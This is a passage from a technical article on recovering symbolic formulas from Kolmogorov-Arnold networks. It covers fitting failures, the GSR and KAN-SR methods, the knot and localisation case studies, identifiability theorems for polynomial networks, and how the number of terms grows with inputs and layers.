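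Suppose that an edge turns the inputs −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 into 1.02, 0.24, 0.01, 0.26 and 0.99. Fitting a square by regression gives $1.000x^2 + 0.004$, with an $R^2$ of 0.9992. Fitting the sine $\sin(bx + \pi/2)$ with $b = 1$ gives $2.19 - 2.19\sin(x + \pi/2)$, with an $R^2$ of 0.9986. Both look right on a plot. As $b$ shrinks towards zero, the fitted sine gets arbitrarily close to the square, so $R^2$ alone gives little reason to prefer the square.

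Many programs therefore also favour simple functions. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025), in *KAN-SR*, rank candidates by

$$\text{mean squared error} \cdot 5^{\Theta}$$

where $\Theta$ is a complexity value that they assign to each function by hand. If the sine has a $\Theta$ one higher than the square, it wins only when its error is less than a fifth of the square's. They call these values arbitrary and tuned them during their experiments.

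The program then puts the chosen function in place of the curve. After it has done this for every edge, only the constants remain to be trained. Liu and colleagues demonstrate the full procedure on

$$f(x,y) = e^{\sin(\pi x) + y^2}$$

Training with penalties and pruning reduced a network with five hidden nodes to one with a single hidden node. The curves on its three edges looked like a sine, a square and an exponential. After those functions replaced the curves, further training lowered the error to the limit of the computer's precision, and the software printed $1.0e^{1.0y^2 + 1.0\sin(3.14x)}$.

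Such a tiny error is strong evidence that the named function is correct, because a wrong function would usually fit noticeably worse. The check is much weaker with noisy data, since several functions can bring the error down to the level of the noise.

The last round of training adjusts the formula's constants to match the data instead of the original network, so the result is a new model rather than a description of that network. It may correct the network's errors or introduce new ones.

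### How the fits go wrong

The library may lack the right function, and for polynomial edges it often does. The form $a(bx+c)^3 + d$ covers only some cubics. Take an edge that computes exactly $x^3 - x$ and receives inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. No choice of constants gives the library's cubic an $R^2$ above 0.70, but

$$-0.378\sin(2.95x)$$

reaches 0.995. The program would therefore report a sine for an edge that is a cubic. For a network with polynomial edges, it is usually better to keep the exact polynomial unless there is some independent reason to expect a sine.

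A spline can learn a function that is missing from the library, as $1/x$ was in the S2KAN experiments. Liu and colleagues found this with a Bessel function, a rapidly oscillating curve that appears in many wave problems.

The search can miss the right function even when it is in the library. Sovrano and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that the error can have many local minima in $b$ and $c$, so the outcome depends on where the search starts. Since several functions often fit almost equally well, the search may also select a different function for a slightly different network.

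They also criticise the standard procedure because it judges each edge by itself. Whether an error matters depends on the layers after it, and an edge's $R^2$ doesn't measure their effect. Suppose a replacement makes a hidden node's value $h$ too large by 0.05. If the next edge computes $e^{3h}$, its output rises by 16%. If the next edge computes $\tanh h$ and $h$ is near 3, its output changes by only 0.0005. If the error is instead in the other direction, so that $h$ falls from 0.03 to −0.02, and the next edge computes $\log h$, its output is undefined.

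### Testing candidates inside the network

Sovrano and colleagues propose judging each candidate function by its effect on the whole network. Their main method, greedy in-context symbolic regression (GSR), picks the most important edge that still has a learned curve and saves all the network's parameters. It puts one candidate on the edge, retrains the whole network for a few steps and measures the error on separate data. Then it restores the saved parameters and tries the next candidate. After the last candidate, it keeps the function with the lowest error and moves to the next edge. The method is greedy because it never revisits a choice.

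Choosing a named function for each edge takes a lot of computation. With a library of 25 functions and 100 training steps per candidate, a single edge takes 2,500 steps, compared with 200 for a whole stage of ordinary training in the same experiments.

A variant that needs less computation gives every edge a weighted mixture of all 25 functions from the start, much like the mixtures in Symbolic-KAN. During training, the program cuts each edge's list to ten functions and eventually to five. Only those five go through the computationally intensive test.

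Sovrano and colleagues tested the methods on ten equations from a benchmark based on Richard Feynman's physics lectures, with up to 2,000 training points and 1,000 test points each. They applied standard fitting and GSR to both spline networks and networks whose edges are sums of bell-shaped curves. They varied one setting at a time from a reference configuration: the number of adding nodes (5 to 100), the strength of the penalty (0.0001 to 0.1) and the number of pruning rounds (1, 3 or 5). The table shows the median squared error on test data for five of the ten equations, and the errors are comparable only within a row.

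| Equation in the benchmark | Standard, splines | Standard, bell curves | GSR, splines | GSR, bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.12.1 | 9.49 | 1.03 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| I.13.4 | 69.4 | 9.59 | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| I.9.18 (Newton's gravitation) | 0.099 | 0.0011 | 0.00025 | 0.00034 |
| II.6.15a | 0.0026 | 0.0022 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| II.34.29a | 0.00022 | 0.000031 | 0.00067 | 0.00049 |

One of the two GSR versions had the lowest median error for seven of the ten equations. For six of those seven, the improvement over standard fitting with splines was statistically significant. The largest reduction was 99.8%, for equation I.12.1, although standard fitting with bell curves already removed 89% of the error there. For the other three equations, standard fitting with bell curves did best. On II.34.29a, GSR with splines had three times the error of standard fitting with splines.

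The results also depended on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the division of the data. Over three seeds at the reference configuration, standard fitting with splines had an average error of 1,310 on equation I.13.4, with a standard deviation of 2,210, a spread so wide that one failed run must account for nearly all of the average. GSR with splines had an average error of 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.39.

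The variant that needs less computation was less reliable and produced no usable result for two of the equations at the reference configuration. Sovrano and colleagues suspect that the program removed the right functions before the weights had settled.

GSR used far more computation than standard fitting in this comparison, and nobody tested how well standard fitting would do with the same amount. Standard fitting also ran without its usual preference for simple functions, because a hand-made complexity score can decide near-ties for the wrong reasons. Most importantly, the tests measured prediction error, and although Sovrano and colleagues inspected the formulas by eye, they did not score how often a method found the true one. Their results are good evidence that in-context testing avoids disastrous substitutions, but weaker evidence that it finds correct formulas.

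### A formula for knots

Recovering a known formula is easier than discovering a new one, because the known answer can guide the choice of inputs, function library and stopping point. The best-known applications of KANs to science, in the original KAN paper, recovered formulas that were already known.

One of them concerns knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, quantities that stay the same when someone deforms the loop without cutting it. One invariant, the signature, is an even whole number. A team at the company DeepMind had earlier trained an MLP to predict the signature from 17 other invariants and examined which inputs influenced its predictions. Mathematicians then noticed that the signature closely follows a quantity called the slope:

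$$\text{slope} = \frac{\lambda\mu_r}{\mu_r^2 + \mu_i^2}$$

The inputs $\lambda$, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$ describe the geometry of the space around the knot. The mathematicians then proved a theorem that limits the gap between the slope and twice the signature. This discovery involved no formula extracted from the network.

Liu and colleagues returned to the same problem with a KAN of shape [17, 1, 14], which has one output for each possible value of the signature. With about 200 parameters, it predicted 81.6% of signatures correctly, compared with 78.0% for DeepMind's MLP, which had about 300,000 parameters. Another group later told them of an MLP that reached 80% with 60 parameters, so the small size is not unique to KANs.

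The plotted edges showed that the network relied mostly on $\mu_r$, and less on $\mu_i$ and $\lambda$. A KAN given only these three inputs still reached 78.2% accuracy. The DeepMind team had found $\mu_i$ to be the most important input, but when Liu and colleagues tested $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$ separately, accuracy was 65.0% with $\mu_r$ and 43.8% with $\mu_i$.

To get formulas, the researchers trained smaller KANs to predict the signature as a number, then automatically replaced the learned curves with named functions. The table compares the results with the mathematicians' formula.

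| Origin | Formula | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | the slope | 83.1% |
| KAN [3, 1] | a sine, an absolute value and an exponential | 62.6% |
| KAN [3, 1, 1] | a tangent of nested exponentials | 71.9% |
| KAN [3, 2, 1] | four exponentials, a sine, a tangent, an arctangent and several powers | 84.0% |
| KAN [3, 2, 1], then fitted as a ratio of polynomials | $0.79\lambda\mu_r \,/\, (\mu_r^2 + 0.59\mu_i^2 + 0.51\mu_i)$ | 82.8% |
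| One KAN [3, 1] divided by another | a ratio of quadratics in $\mu_r$ and $\lambda$ | 77.8% |

The most accurate formula is the hardest to read, and no part of it resembles the slope. The ratio of polynomials resembles the slope, especially once its numerator and denominator are divided by the coefficient of $\mu_r^2$, as in the table. But it gives $\mu_i^2$ little more than half the weight of $\mu_r^2$ and has an extra term in $\mu_i$. Liu and colleagues found it only after assuming that the answer was a ratio of polynomials, which the slope is. They had also chosen the signature as the target and reduced the inputs from 17 to three.

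In a further experiment, a KAN was given all 18 invariants, including the signature, with none set as the target in advance. It was trained to distinguish real knots from fake ones made by shuffling each invariant's values across the dataset. A network can do this only by finding a relation among the invariants of real knots. The function on the last edge was a fixed bell curve peaking at zero, so the outputs of the other edges had to sum to nearly zero for real knots.

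They trained 200 such networks, which fell into three groups. One group found the signature's dependence on $\mu_r$ and $\lambda$ again. In another, three edges looked like logarithms, which gave

$$-\log V + \log\mu_r + \log\lambda = 0$$

or $V = \mu_r\lambda$, where $V$ is an invariant called the cusp volume. This is true by definition. The third group pointed to an inequality between two lengths that was already in the literature. Liu and colleagues wrote of this experiment that "we have not discovered anything new yet".

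### Where electrons stop moving

Their second study concerns Anderson localisation. An electron's quantum wave spreads throughout an orderly material, but disorder can confine the wave to a small region, and the electron then no longer carries current. In some models, a boundary called the mobility edge separates waves that spread from waves that stay confined.

Liu and colleagues simulated three models whose mobility edges physicists had already derived. The KAN had to classify each wave as spread out or confined, so the mobility edge lies where the network's last sum equals zero. They present the study as the story of an imaginary doctoral student, Alice, who makes all the decisions without knowing the answers.

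For the simplest model, Alice fixes two of the edges in advance. The KAN then only has to learn the boundary as a curve in one variable, the energy $E$, and the learned curve matches the theory well.

In the next model, the inputs are $E$, a phase $\phi$ and two settings of the material, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. A KAN of shape [4, 2, 1, 1] classified 98.7% of waves correctly and ignored $\phi$, as the theory requires. Since most curves looked straight or quadratic, Alice restricts the library to lines and squares. Accuracy rises slightly, and the software prints a formula with seven terms. Dividing it by the coefficient of $\alpha E$ gives

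$$\alpha E + 2.14\lambda - 2.59 + 0.17\alpha^2 + 0.07E^2 + 0.04\alpha + 0.03E = 0$$

The theoretical boundary is $\alpha E + 2\lambda - 2 = 0$. Liu and colleagues suggest that Alice could get close to it by crossing out small terms and rounding the coefficients to small whole numbers. Dropping the last four terms on the left leaves

$$\alpha E + 2.14\lambda - 2.59 = 0$$

Rounding to the nearest whole numbers then gives −3 as the last term, where the theory has −2. For $\alpha = 0$, the rounded formula puts the boundary at $\lambda = 1.5$ instead of 1. The printed formula classifies 99.0% of waves correctly, even though it puts the boundary at $\lambda = 1.21$ instead of 1 when $\alpha = E = 0$. Classification accuracy is a weak test of a boundary because waves far from it are easy to classify.

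The third model has a setting $p$ in place of $\alpha$, and its boundary is

$$\lambda\cosh p = E + e^p$$

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. The shape [4, 2, 1, 1] now reached only about 75%, so Alice moves to [4, 3, 1, 1], which reached 98.4%. Automatic fitting with a large library lowered this to 97.1% and gave a long formula with nested sines, arctangents and an exponential. When she takes over by hand, she prunes the network back to two nodes in the first hidden layer and sets the edges that don't involve $p$ to lines or squares, which gives 97.7%. If she then guesses that $p$ enters through a cosh, accuracy is just under 97%. If she uses squares there too, it is 95.4%.

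Guessing a cosh supplies part of the answer, but the resulting formula contains squares of cosh terms and of $\lambda$, which the theoretical one does not. Neither the automatic procedure nor Alice's choices led to the theoretical formula, which is shorter and classifies 98.6% of the waves correctly, more than any of the extracted formulas.

### Recovering textbook equations

Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez got much further with known equations by simplifying each problem before fitting any curves. Their program, KAN-SR, trains an ordinary network on the data and uses it to test for structure. If adding the same number to two inputs never changes the output, then only their difference matters:

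$$f(x_1 + a,\ x_2 + a) = f(x_1, x_2)$$

Newton's law of gravitation for two masses has nine inputs: the gravitational constant, the two masses and their six coordinates. The program can test whether two inputs enter only through their difference, and three such tests replace the six coordinates with three differences. Similar tests check whether two inputs enter only through their sum, product or ratio, or whether the function is a product of two factors that share no inputs. The program can also take the logarithm of the output, which turns $e^{\sin x_1 + \sin x_2}$ into $\sin x_1 + \sin x_2$.

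A one-layer KAN then handles each smaller problem. Its nodes can multiply as well as add, so it can represent products directly. After naming the curves, the program readjusts all the constants to reduce the error of the final output.

KAN-SR was tested on another benchmark based on Feynman's lectures, with inputs that cover realistic ranges. The table shows the share of equations for which each method found the true form. The symbolic regression program PySR had the best results among the older methods.

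| Difficulty | PySR | KAN-SR | KAN-SR with irrelevant inputs added | KAN-SR with 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60.0% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 53.3% |
| Medium | 30.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 25.0% |
| Hard | 4.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 4.0% |

When irrelevant inputs were added, PySR's scores fell to 20%, 5% and 0%, so KAN-SR's lead grew. The PySR figures come from an earlier paper, and only KAN-SR was tested on the noisy data.

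The structural tests came from AI Feynman, an older program that solved 30% of the easy equations and hardly any of the others. The tests alone are therefore not enough, but the experiments don't show how much the KAN adds. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez used no deeper KANs in these experiments, and they say their approach works well only when the simplifications, a single layer and the library suffice. Textbook equations suit it because each has a closed formula and the data include all its variables.

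They also applied KAN-SR to a simulated fermentation in which microbes grow by consuming a nutrient. The data came from 12 runs of 80 hours, with 2% noise. A neural network first estimated the growth rate from the noisy measurements, and KAN-SR then looked for its formula. If $X$ is the concentration of microbes and $S$ that of the nutrient, the true growth rate and the recovered one are

$$\frac{30.87\,XS}{(X + 121.87)(S + 105.4)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.25\,XS}{S + 103.51}$$

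The recovered formula lacks the factor $X + 121.87$, which represents how crowding slows the microbes' growth. The data barely showed this effect because the starting values and the yield kept $X$ below about 6.7 in every run, and at that level crowding slows growth by only 5%. Since $30.87/121.87$ is 0.25, the recovered formula is nearly exact for small $X$. But in a denser culture with $X = 120$, it would predict almost twice the true growth.

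Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez report that concentrations simulated from the recovered equations agreed closely with the test data. But a coefficient in their printed equation for the nutrient is about a tenth of its true size, which is hard to reconcile with that agreement and may be a misprint.

### Problems without a known formula

Sometimes there is no known formula to recover. For example, the Falkner–Skan equation, which describes the thin layer of slow fluid along a wedge in a stream, has no closed-form solution. Patukuri, Rao and Mallikarjunaiah (2026), in *Neural Network Solvers for Nonlinear ODEs*, trained networks to satisfy this and four other differential equations. For Falkner–Skan, their best spline KAN had a relative error of 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ with 80 parameters. Their best KAN with Chebyshev edges had an error nine times as large with 245 parameters, and three of its 15 training runs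 failed. The Chebyshev KAN's edges also contained tanh and sigmoid functions, so they were not polynomials.

They then fitted the form $a\,f(bx+c)+d$ to every edge, choosing $f$ from eight functions that included the square, the exponential, the sine and tanh. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 95% of the edges reached an $R^2$ above 0.99, and the median $R^2$ was at least 0.998.

An $R^2$ of 0.998 still leaves a typical error of 4.5% of the edge's standard deviation, while the spline network's error was less than one part in a million. Replacing the learned curves with the named functions would very likely lose most of that accuracy unless retraining could restore it. Patukuri and colleagues describe the matches as a first step towards symbolic regression and report no formula for a whole network.

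One of their other problems would have allowed a simple check. The logistic equation, a basic model of population growth, has the solution

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\tfrac{x}{2}$$

A single edge using tanh, which is on the paper's list of functions, could represent the solution exactly. The paper's spline KAN spread it over ten edges, so finding a good match for each edge would not by itself show that one edge was enough.

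In engineering, a substituted function may also have to preserve a physical guarantee. In *Can KAN CANs?*, Thakolkaran, Guo and colleagues (2025) use KANs to model rubber-like materials, which store energy when deformed and then return to their original shape. To keep the modelled material stable, they allow only edge functions that never decrease and never bend downwards. Sums and compositions of such functions keep both properties, so the stored energy, as a function of three measures of deformation, has them too. They report that training without these constraints fails when the data contain only deformations and total forces.

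Ordinary symbolic fitting could undo this guarantee without visibly worsening the fit, so the method uses a version of symbolic regression that respects the constraints. An exponential with positive constants always satisfies them, and a square satisfies them for inputs above its lowest point. A sine eventually violates both conditions. The sine that matched the five samples earlier, with an $R^2$ of 0.9986, starts to bend downwards at $x = 1.57$ and to fall at $x = 3.14$. Both points lie outside the sampled range, but a simulated part under heavy load could reach them, and the model would then predict that the material releases energy as the deformation increases.

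## Why one network can yield several formulas

A function built from polynomial edges has only one expanded form but usually many nested forms. Two people can therefore train networks that compute the same function, extract an exact formula from each, and disagree about what the hidden nodes do.

### One expanded form, many nested forms

Two polynomials in $x$ that agree on a whole interval have the same coefficients, because their difference is zero at infinitely many points and a nonzero polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros. The same argument, applied to one input at a time, works for several inputs if the polynomials agree on an open region, where each input can vary a little independently of the others. A polynomial with like terms collected can therefore be written in only one way, apart from the order of its terms.

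The argument fails without an open region. For example, if every example in a dataset satisfies $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, then $xy$ and $xy + 5(x^2 + y^2 - 1)$ fit the data equally well. But they are different functions, and running the network on inputs off this circle shows which one it computes.

Nested forms are not unique even on an open region. Take a hidden node that holds $h = x + y$ and a next edge that squares it. Training could just as well have produced a node that holds $2h + 1$, with a next edge that undoes the change:

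$$\left(\frac{t-1}{2}\right)^2 = 0.25t^2 - 0.5t + 0.25$$

For $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, the first node holds $x + y = 5$, and its edge squares this to give 25. The second node holds $2(x + y) + 1 = 11$, and its edge gives $11^2/4 - 11/2 + 1/4 = 25$. Any nonzero scale and any shift would work in place of the 2 and the 1, and the new edge would have the same degree as the old one. Each hidden node therefore allows infinitely many nested forms. The added 1 can also come from either incoming edge, or partly from both.

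### Several ways to multiply

Two networks can also differ in ways that no rescaling undoes. The trained networks for $xy$ in the original KAN paper and in *KAN 2.0* use different identities:

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x^2+y^2)}{2} = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

Both networks have a node that holds $x + y$. The other node holds $x^2 + y^2$ in the first network and $x - y$ in the second. Swapping the inputs 2 and 3 leaves $x^2 + y^2$ at 13 but changes $x - y$ from −1 to 1, so $x - y$ is not a function of $x^2 + y^2$.

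The second identity belongs to an infinite family, with one member for every nonzero $a$:

$$xy = \frac{(x+ay)^2 - (x-ay)^2}{4a}$$

With $a = 10$, the nodes hold $x + 10y$ and $x - 10y$. A reader might conclude that $y$ matters more than $x$, although the output depends on both in the same way.

Even a chain with a single hidden node can be ambiguous. The Chebyshev polynomials $T_2$ and $T_3$ give the same result in either order:

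$$T_2(T_3(x)) = T_3(T_2(x)) = 32x^6 - 48x^4 + 18x^2 - 1$$

The hidden value is $4x^3 - 3x$, an odd function of $x$, in one order and $2x^2 - 1$, an even function, in the other.

### Harmless relabelling and changes of meaning

Replacing $h$ by $2h + 1$ changes the numbers but not the information they carry, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Reordering the nodes of a layer also loses no information. These changes can still mislead a reader. A negative scale makes a node's value fall where it used to rise, and the term $-0.5t$ in the example above comes only from the shift.

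Software can avoid this confusion by adopting a convention. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026), which describes a method for extracting formulas from neural networks, gives each product a single shared scale and sets the leading coefficient of every factor to 1. For a KAN, one could require each hidden value to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the data, and fix its sign.

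No convention turns $x - y$ into $x^2 + y^2$. A reader could describe the first network as measuring its inputs' squared distance from zero and the second as comparing its inputs. Each description is correct for that network, but neither is a fact about multiplication.

### Recovering the weights from the function

A network is identifiable if the function it computes determines its weights, apart from changes such as reordering hidden nodes that never affect the function. Most theorems on this subject concern MLPs that apply a polynomial at each node. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose hidden nodes raise a weighted sum to a fixed power $r$. In these networks, multiplying a hidden node's incoming weights by $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha^r$ also leaves the function unchanged.

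Counting can show that such a network is not identifiable. The functions that one network shape can compute, together with certain limiting cases, form a geometric object called a neurovariety. Usevich and colleagues explain that a typical function has only finitely many essentially different networks exactly when the dimension of the neurovariety equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden nodes. A network with two inputs, two squaring nodes and one output has six weights, so the dimension would have to be 4. But the output always has the form $Ax^2 + Bxy + Cy^2$, with three coefficients, so the dimension is at most 3. The missing dimension corresponds to the free number $a$ in the family of networks for $xy$.

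With cubes instead of squares, the same small network is identifiable for almost all weights. Usevich and colleagues also prove that deep networks have only finitely many essentially different versions if no layer is wider than the one before it and every layer before the output has at least two nodes. Squares are enough for these networks if they have at least two outputs, but a single output requires a power of at least 3 in the last hidden layer. For layers of any width $d \geq 2$, a power of at least $2d - 1$ is enough. They conjecture that there is only one version, but have proved this only for networks with one hidden layer. Adding a spare node to any hidden layer allows infinitely many networks for the same function.

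The theorems hold for almost all weights, and Usevich and colleagues give an exception. A network with two outputs computes

$$(x_1^2 + x_2^2)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad (x_1^2 - x_2^2)^2$$

For $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, the outputs are 25 and 9. One version of the network has 5 and 3 in its second hidden layer and squares them. Another has 5 and 4, where the 4 is $2x_1x_2$, and computes the second output as $25 - 16$. A network with random weights would almost never have two such versions. But short formulas often have weights that are exactly zero or exactly equal, so a network that has learned one may be close to a network that does.

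Recent work extends these results from single powers to general polynomials. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, look for a node function $\sigma$ such that $\sigma(p_1), \dots, \sigma(p_k)$ satisfy no linear relation whenever the polynomials $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are distinct and non-constant. If two networks computed the same function, subtracting one from the other would give a relation of this kind unless their last hidden nodes matched. The argument then moves back one layer at a time. Squares do not have the property:

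$$(x+y)^2 + (x-y)^2 = 2x^2 + 2y^2$$

Chang and Hendi (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree*, proved enough of this to settle the question for networks without biases and for almost every $\sigma$ of sufficiently high degree with $\sigma(0) = 0$. In this case, only the order of the nodes can vary, provided that no node is inactive or a duplicate. Their theorem requires a degree of at least $10D^2 - 9D + 4$, where $D$ is the width of the widest layer before the output. That is 26 for width 2 and 209 for width 5, although they do not claim that such high degrees are necessary.

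Residual networks, in which each layer adds its input to its result, need much lower degrees. Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable*, prove that for almost every $\sigma$ of degree 5 or more, the function determines almost all choices of weights completely, including the order of the nodes. The bound is the same for every width and depth. In their smallest example, with one input, two layers and squares, the output is

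$$x + (a^2+b^2)x^2 + 2a^2b^2x^3 + a^4b^2x^4$$

If the last three coefficients are 5, 12 and 18, then $a^2 = 2 \cdot 18/12 = 3$ and $b^2 = 2$, so the expanded form determines both weights except for their signs. But if the output is $x + 5x^2$, either layer could have done the squaring.

### How far the theorems cover polynomial KANs

In all these theorems, the node functions are fixed and only the weights vary. A polynomial KAN learns a separate polynomial for each edge, so the theorems do not apply to it. With quadratic edges, uniqueness can fail for every choice of coefficients. Suppose that a KAN with one output squares two hidden values and adds the results:

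$$h_1^2 + h_2^2 = \tfrac12(h_1+h_2)^2 + \tfrac12(h_1-h_2)^2$$

Since $h_1$ and $h_2$ are sums of functions of single inputs, $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$ are too, so a KAN of the same shape and degree can compute them instead. Linear terms in the last edges can be rewritten in the same way, and a similar identity works for a difference of squares. A general pair of cubic edges does not allow this mixing.

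*On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (Liu, Chatzi and Lai, 2025) gives a uniqueness result for KANs with one hidden node and any continuous edge functions, including polynomials. If at least two inputs matter and the last edge function always rises or always falls, the hidden value is unique except for scale and shift. The relativistic rule for adding velocities meets these conditions, so any KAN that represents it exactly with one hidden node and such a last edge must use rapidity as its hidden value, up to the choice of unit and zero point.

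They leave the case of several hidden nodes open. They also point out that, as the amount of data grows, a fitted network can approach the right function while its edge functions never converge, for instance because their signs keep flipping.

A related model has linear edges in the first layer and learned polynomials in the second. Comon, Qi and Usevich (2016), in *Identifiability of an X-rank decomposition of polynomial maps*, prove results on when such a decomposition is unique and illustrate the model with

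$$f(x,y) = g_1(x+y) + g_2(x-y) + g_3(x)$$

where $g_1(t) = t^3 + t^2$, $g_2(t) = t^3 - t^2$ and $g_3(t) = -2t^3$. The expanded form is $6xy^2 + 4xy$. Adding $t$ to both $g_1$ and $g_2$ and subtracting $2t$ from $g_3$ leaves $f$ unchanged, because $(x+y) + (x-y) - 2x = 0$. A linear term in one of these edges therefore means nothing by itself.

### A sine or a cubic

The formulas so far have been different ways of writing the same function. Different functions can also be hard to tell apart when the data are finite and noisy. The table compares three functions whose Taylor series at zero start with the same linear and cubic terms.

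| Function | $x = 0.5$ | $x = 1$ | $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sin x$ | 0.479 | 0.841 | 0.14 |
| $x - x^3/6$ | 0.479 | 0.833 | −1.50 |
| $\sqrt2\,\tanh(x/\sqrt2)$ | 0.480 | 0.861 | 1.37 |

Suppose the true law is the sine and the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, where the cubic stays within about 0.008 of the sine. If each measurement has random noise of about 0.05, the cubic fits better than the sine about 40% of the time with 100 measurements and less than 1% of the time with 10,000.

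A network makes the sine and the cubic harder to tell apart because training adjusts the cubic's coefficients. The best cubic for the sine on this interval is about $0.998x - 0.158x^3$, which differs from it by at most about 0.001. With the same noise, the remaining mismatch would reach twice its uncertainty only after roughly 100,000 measurements.

An edge's operating range can be much narrower than the range of the network's inputs. The gap between $\sin x$ and $x - x^3/6$ shrinks with roughly the fifth power of the range, so halving the range makes the gap about 32 times smaller. If an edge receives only values between −0.5 and 0.5, the two curves differ by at most 0.0003 there, even if the network's inputs span a much wider range.

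A good cubic fit is therefore weak evidence of a cubic law. A network with cubic edges can return only polynomials, and almost any smooth curve looks like a cubic over a narrow enough range. Symbolic fitting can also fail to recognize a true cubic, as it did with the edge $x^3 - x$. The eight-function library in *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (2026) also lacks any combination of $x$ with $x^3$, although it contains $x$, $x^3$ and $\sin x$ separately.

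### An accurate network with a misleading decomposition

A network can predict well even though its parts are misleading. When Bagrow and Bongard trained networks to learn $\sin(x)/x$ as a product of two edge functions, S2KAN recovered both factors, with 100% symbolic fidelity. The standard spline KAN was also accurate, but neither of its curves resembled a simple function, and its symbolic fidelity was 0%.

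The data give the spline KAN no reason to prefer the factors $\sin x$ and $1/x$. For any function $c$ that is never zero,

$$\frac{\sin x}{x} = \big(c(x)\sin x\big)\cdot\frac{1}{c(x)\,x}$$

With $c(x) = e^x$, one edge contains a growing exponential and the other a shrinking one. The exponentials cancel in the product, but a reader looking at either curve alone could mistake the exponential for part of the phenomenon. Restricting the edges to named functions still allows more than one factorization, since $\cos(x/2)$ times $2\sin(x/2)/x$ gives the same product.

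Polynomial edges would limit this freedom. If the product is $x^3 - x$, the factor $c$ can only move whole polynomial factors from one edge to the other. Apart from order and constant multipliers, there are four possible pairs: $1$ and $x^3 - x$, $x$ and $x^2 - 1$, $x - 1$ and $x^2 + x$, or $x + 1$ and $x^2 - x$. A reader could list all four but would still need another reason to choose one.

### Tests that narrow the choice

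Training several networks from different random seeds, as Sovrano and colleagues did to test symbolic fitting, shows which parts of a formula recur. The expanded forms should agree up to noise. To compare hidden nodes, one can run the same inputs through two networks and correlate the nodes' values. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that the nodes differ only by scale and shift on those inputs. For inputs spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1, the nodes $x^2 + y^2$ and $x - y$ have a correlation of zero. Agreement between seeds does not prove that a formula is correct, because cubic networks trained on a sine between −1 and 1 could all produce nearly the same wrong cubic.

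New data help most where the candidate formulas disagree. At $x = 3$, the sine gives 0.14 and the best cubic from above gives −1.26. With noise of 0.05, this gap is 28 times the noise, so one measurement there distinguishes the two formulas better than 100,000 measurements between −1 and 1.

Interventions on hidden values can distinguish networks that agree on every input. Suppose both multiplying networks run on $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, but the second hidden node is given the value it would have for $x = y = 1$. In the network with $x^2 + y^2$, that value is 2, and the output becomes $(25 - 2)/2 = 11.5$. In the network with $x - y$, that value is 0, and the output becomes $25/4 = 6.25$. Changing a node from $h$ to $2h + 1$ would not affect the result, because the next edge undoes the change. The test therefore detects differences in how the networks work, but it cannot show which network is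 closer to a process in the world.

Some properties depend only on the function, so every correct formula must share them. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* uses one such property to test whether two inputs contribute separately. In its simplest form, the test calculates

$$F(x,y) - F(x,0) - F(0,y) + F(0,0)$$

The result is zero everywhere if $F$ is a function of $x$ plus a function of $y$. For $F = xy$, the result is 6 at $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, whichever network computed the product, so no rewriting can separate the contributions of $x$ and $y$.

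Knowing what the inputs stand for can rule out further formulas. If $x$ is a length and $y$ is a time, $x + y$ has no physical meaning, and neither multiplying network describes a physical mechanism, even though $xy$ may be the correct law. If $x$ is an angle, a full turn must leave the answer unchanged. Only constant polynomials repeat this way, so a cubic can be right for at most part of a turn.

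## How the formula grows with inputs and layers

Most of the polynomials so far have had one or two inputs and fit on one line. With more inputs, the expanded form can have millions of terms even if every edge function is quadratic.

### Counting the terms

Each term of a polynomial is a coefficient times a product of input powers, such as $x_1^2x_3$. The effective degree $D$ limits the sum of the exponents. To count the possible products for $n$ inputs, we can draw each one as a row of $D$ circles and $n$ bars. The circles before the first bar give the exponent of $x_1$, those between the first and second bars give the exponent of $x_2$, and so on. Any circles after the last bar are unused. For three inputs and $D = 4$, the row

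$$\circ\,\circ\,|\,|\,\circ\,|\,\circ$$

stands for $x_1^2x_3$, with one circle left over. Each row gives one product and each product has one row, so the number of products is the number of ways to place the $D$ circles in $n + D$ positions:

$$\binom{n+D}{D}$$

Two layers of quadratic edges have an effective degree of 4. With 10 inputs, a polynomial of this degree has at most 1,001 terms, and with 100 inputs it has at most 4,598,126. For a fixed degree $D$, this maximum grows roughly like $n^D$, where $n$ is the number of inputs.

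### Products that a KAN cannot form

A KAN with two quadratic layers cannot produce most of these terms. Each node in its hidden layer holds a sum of quadratics, one for each input:

$$h = p_1(x_1) + p_2(x_2) + \dots + p_n(x_n)$$

Squaring $h$ multiplies these quadratics two at a time, so no term contains three different inputs. The expanded form can have a constant, four powers of each input, and four products for each pair of inputs: $x_ix_k$, $x_i^2x_k$, $x_ix_k^2$ and $x_i^2x_k^2$. The maximum is therefore

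$$1 + 4n + 4\cdot\frac{n(n-1)}{2} = 2n^2 + 2n + 1$$

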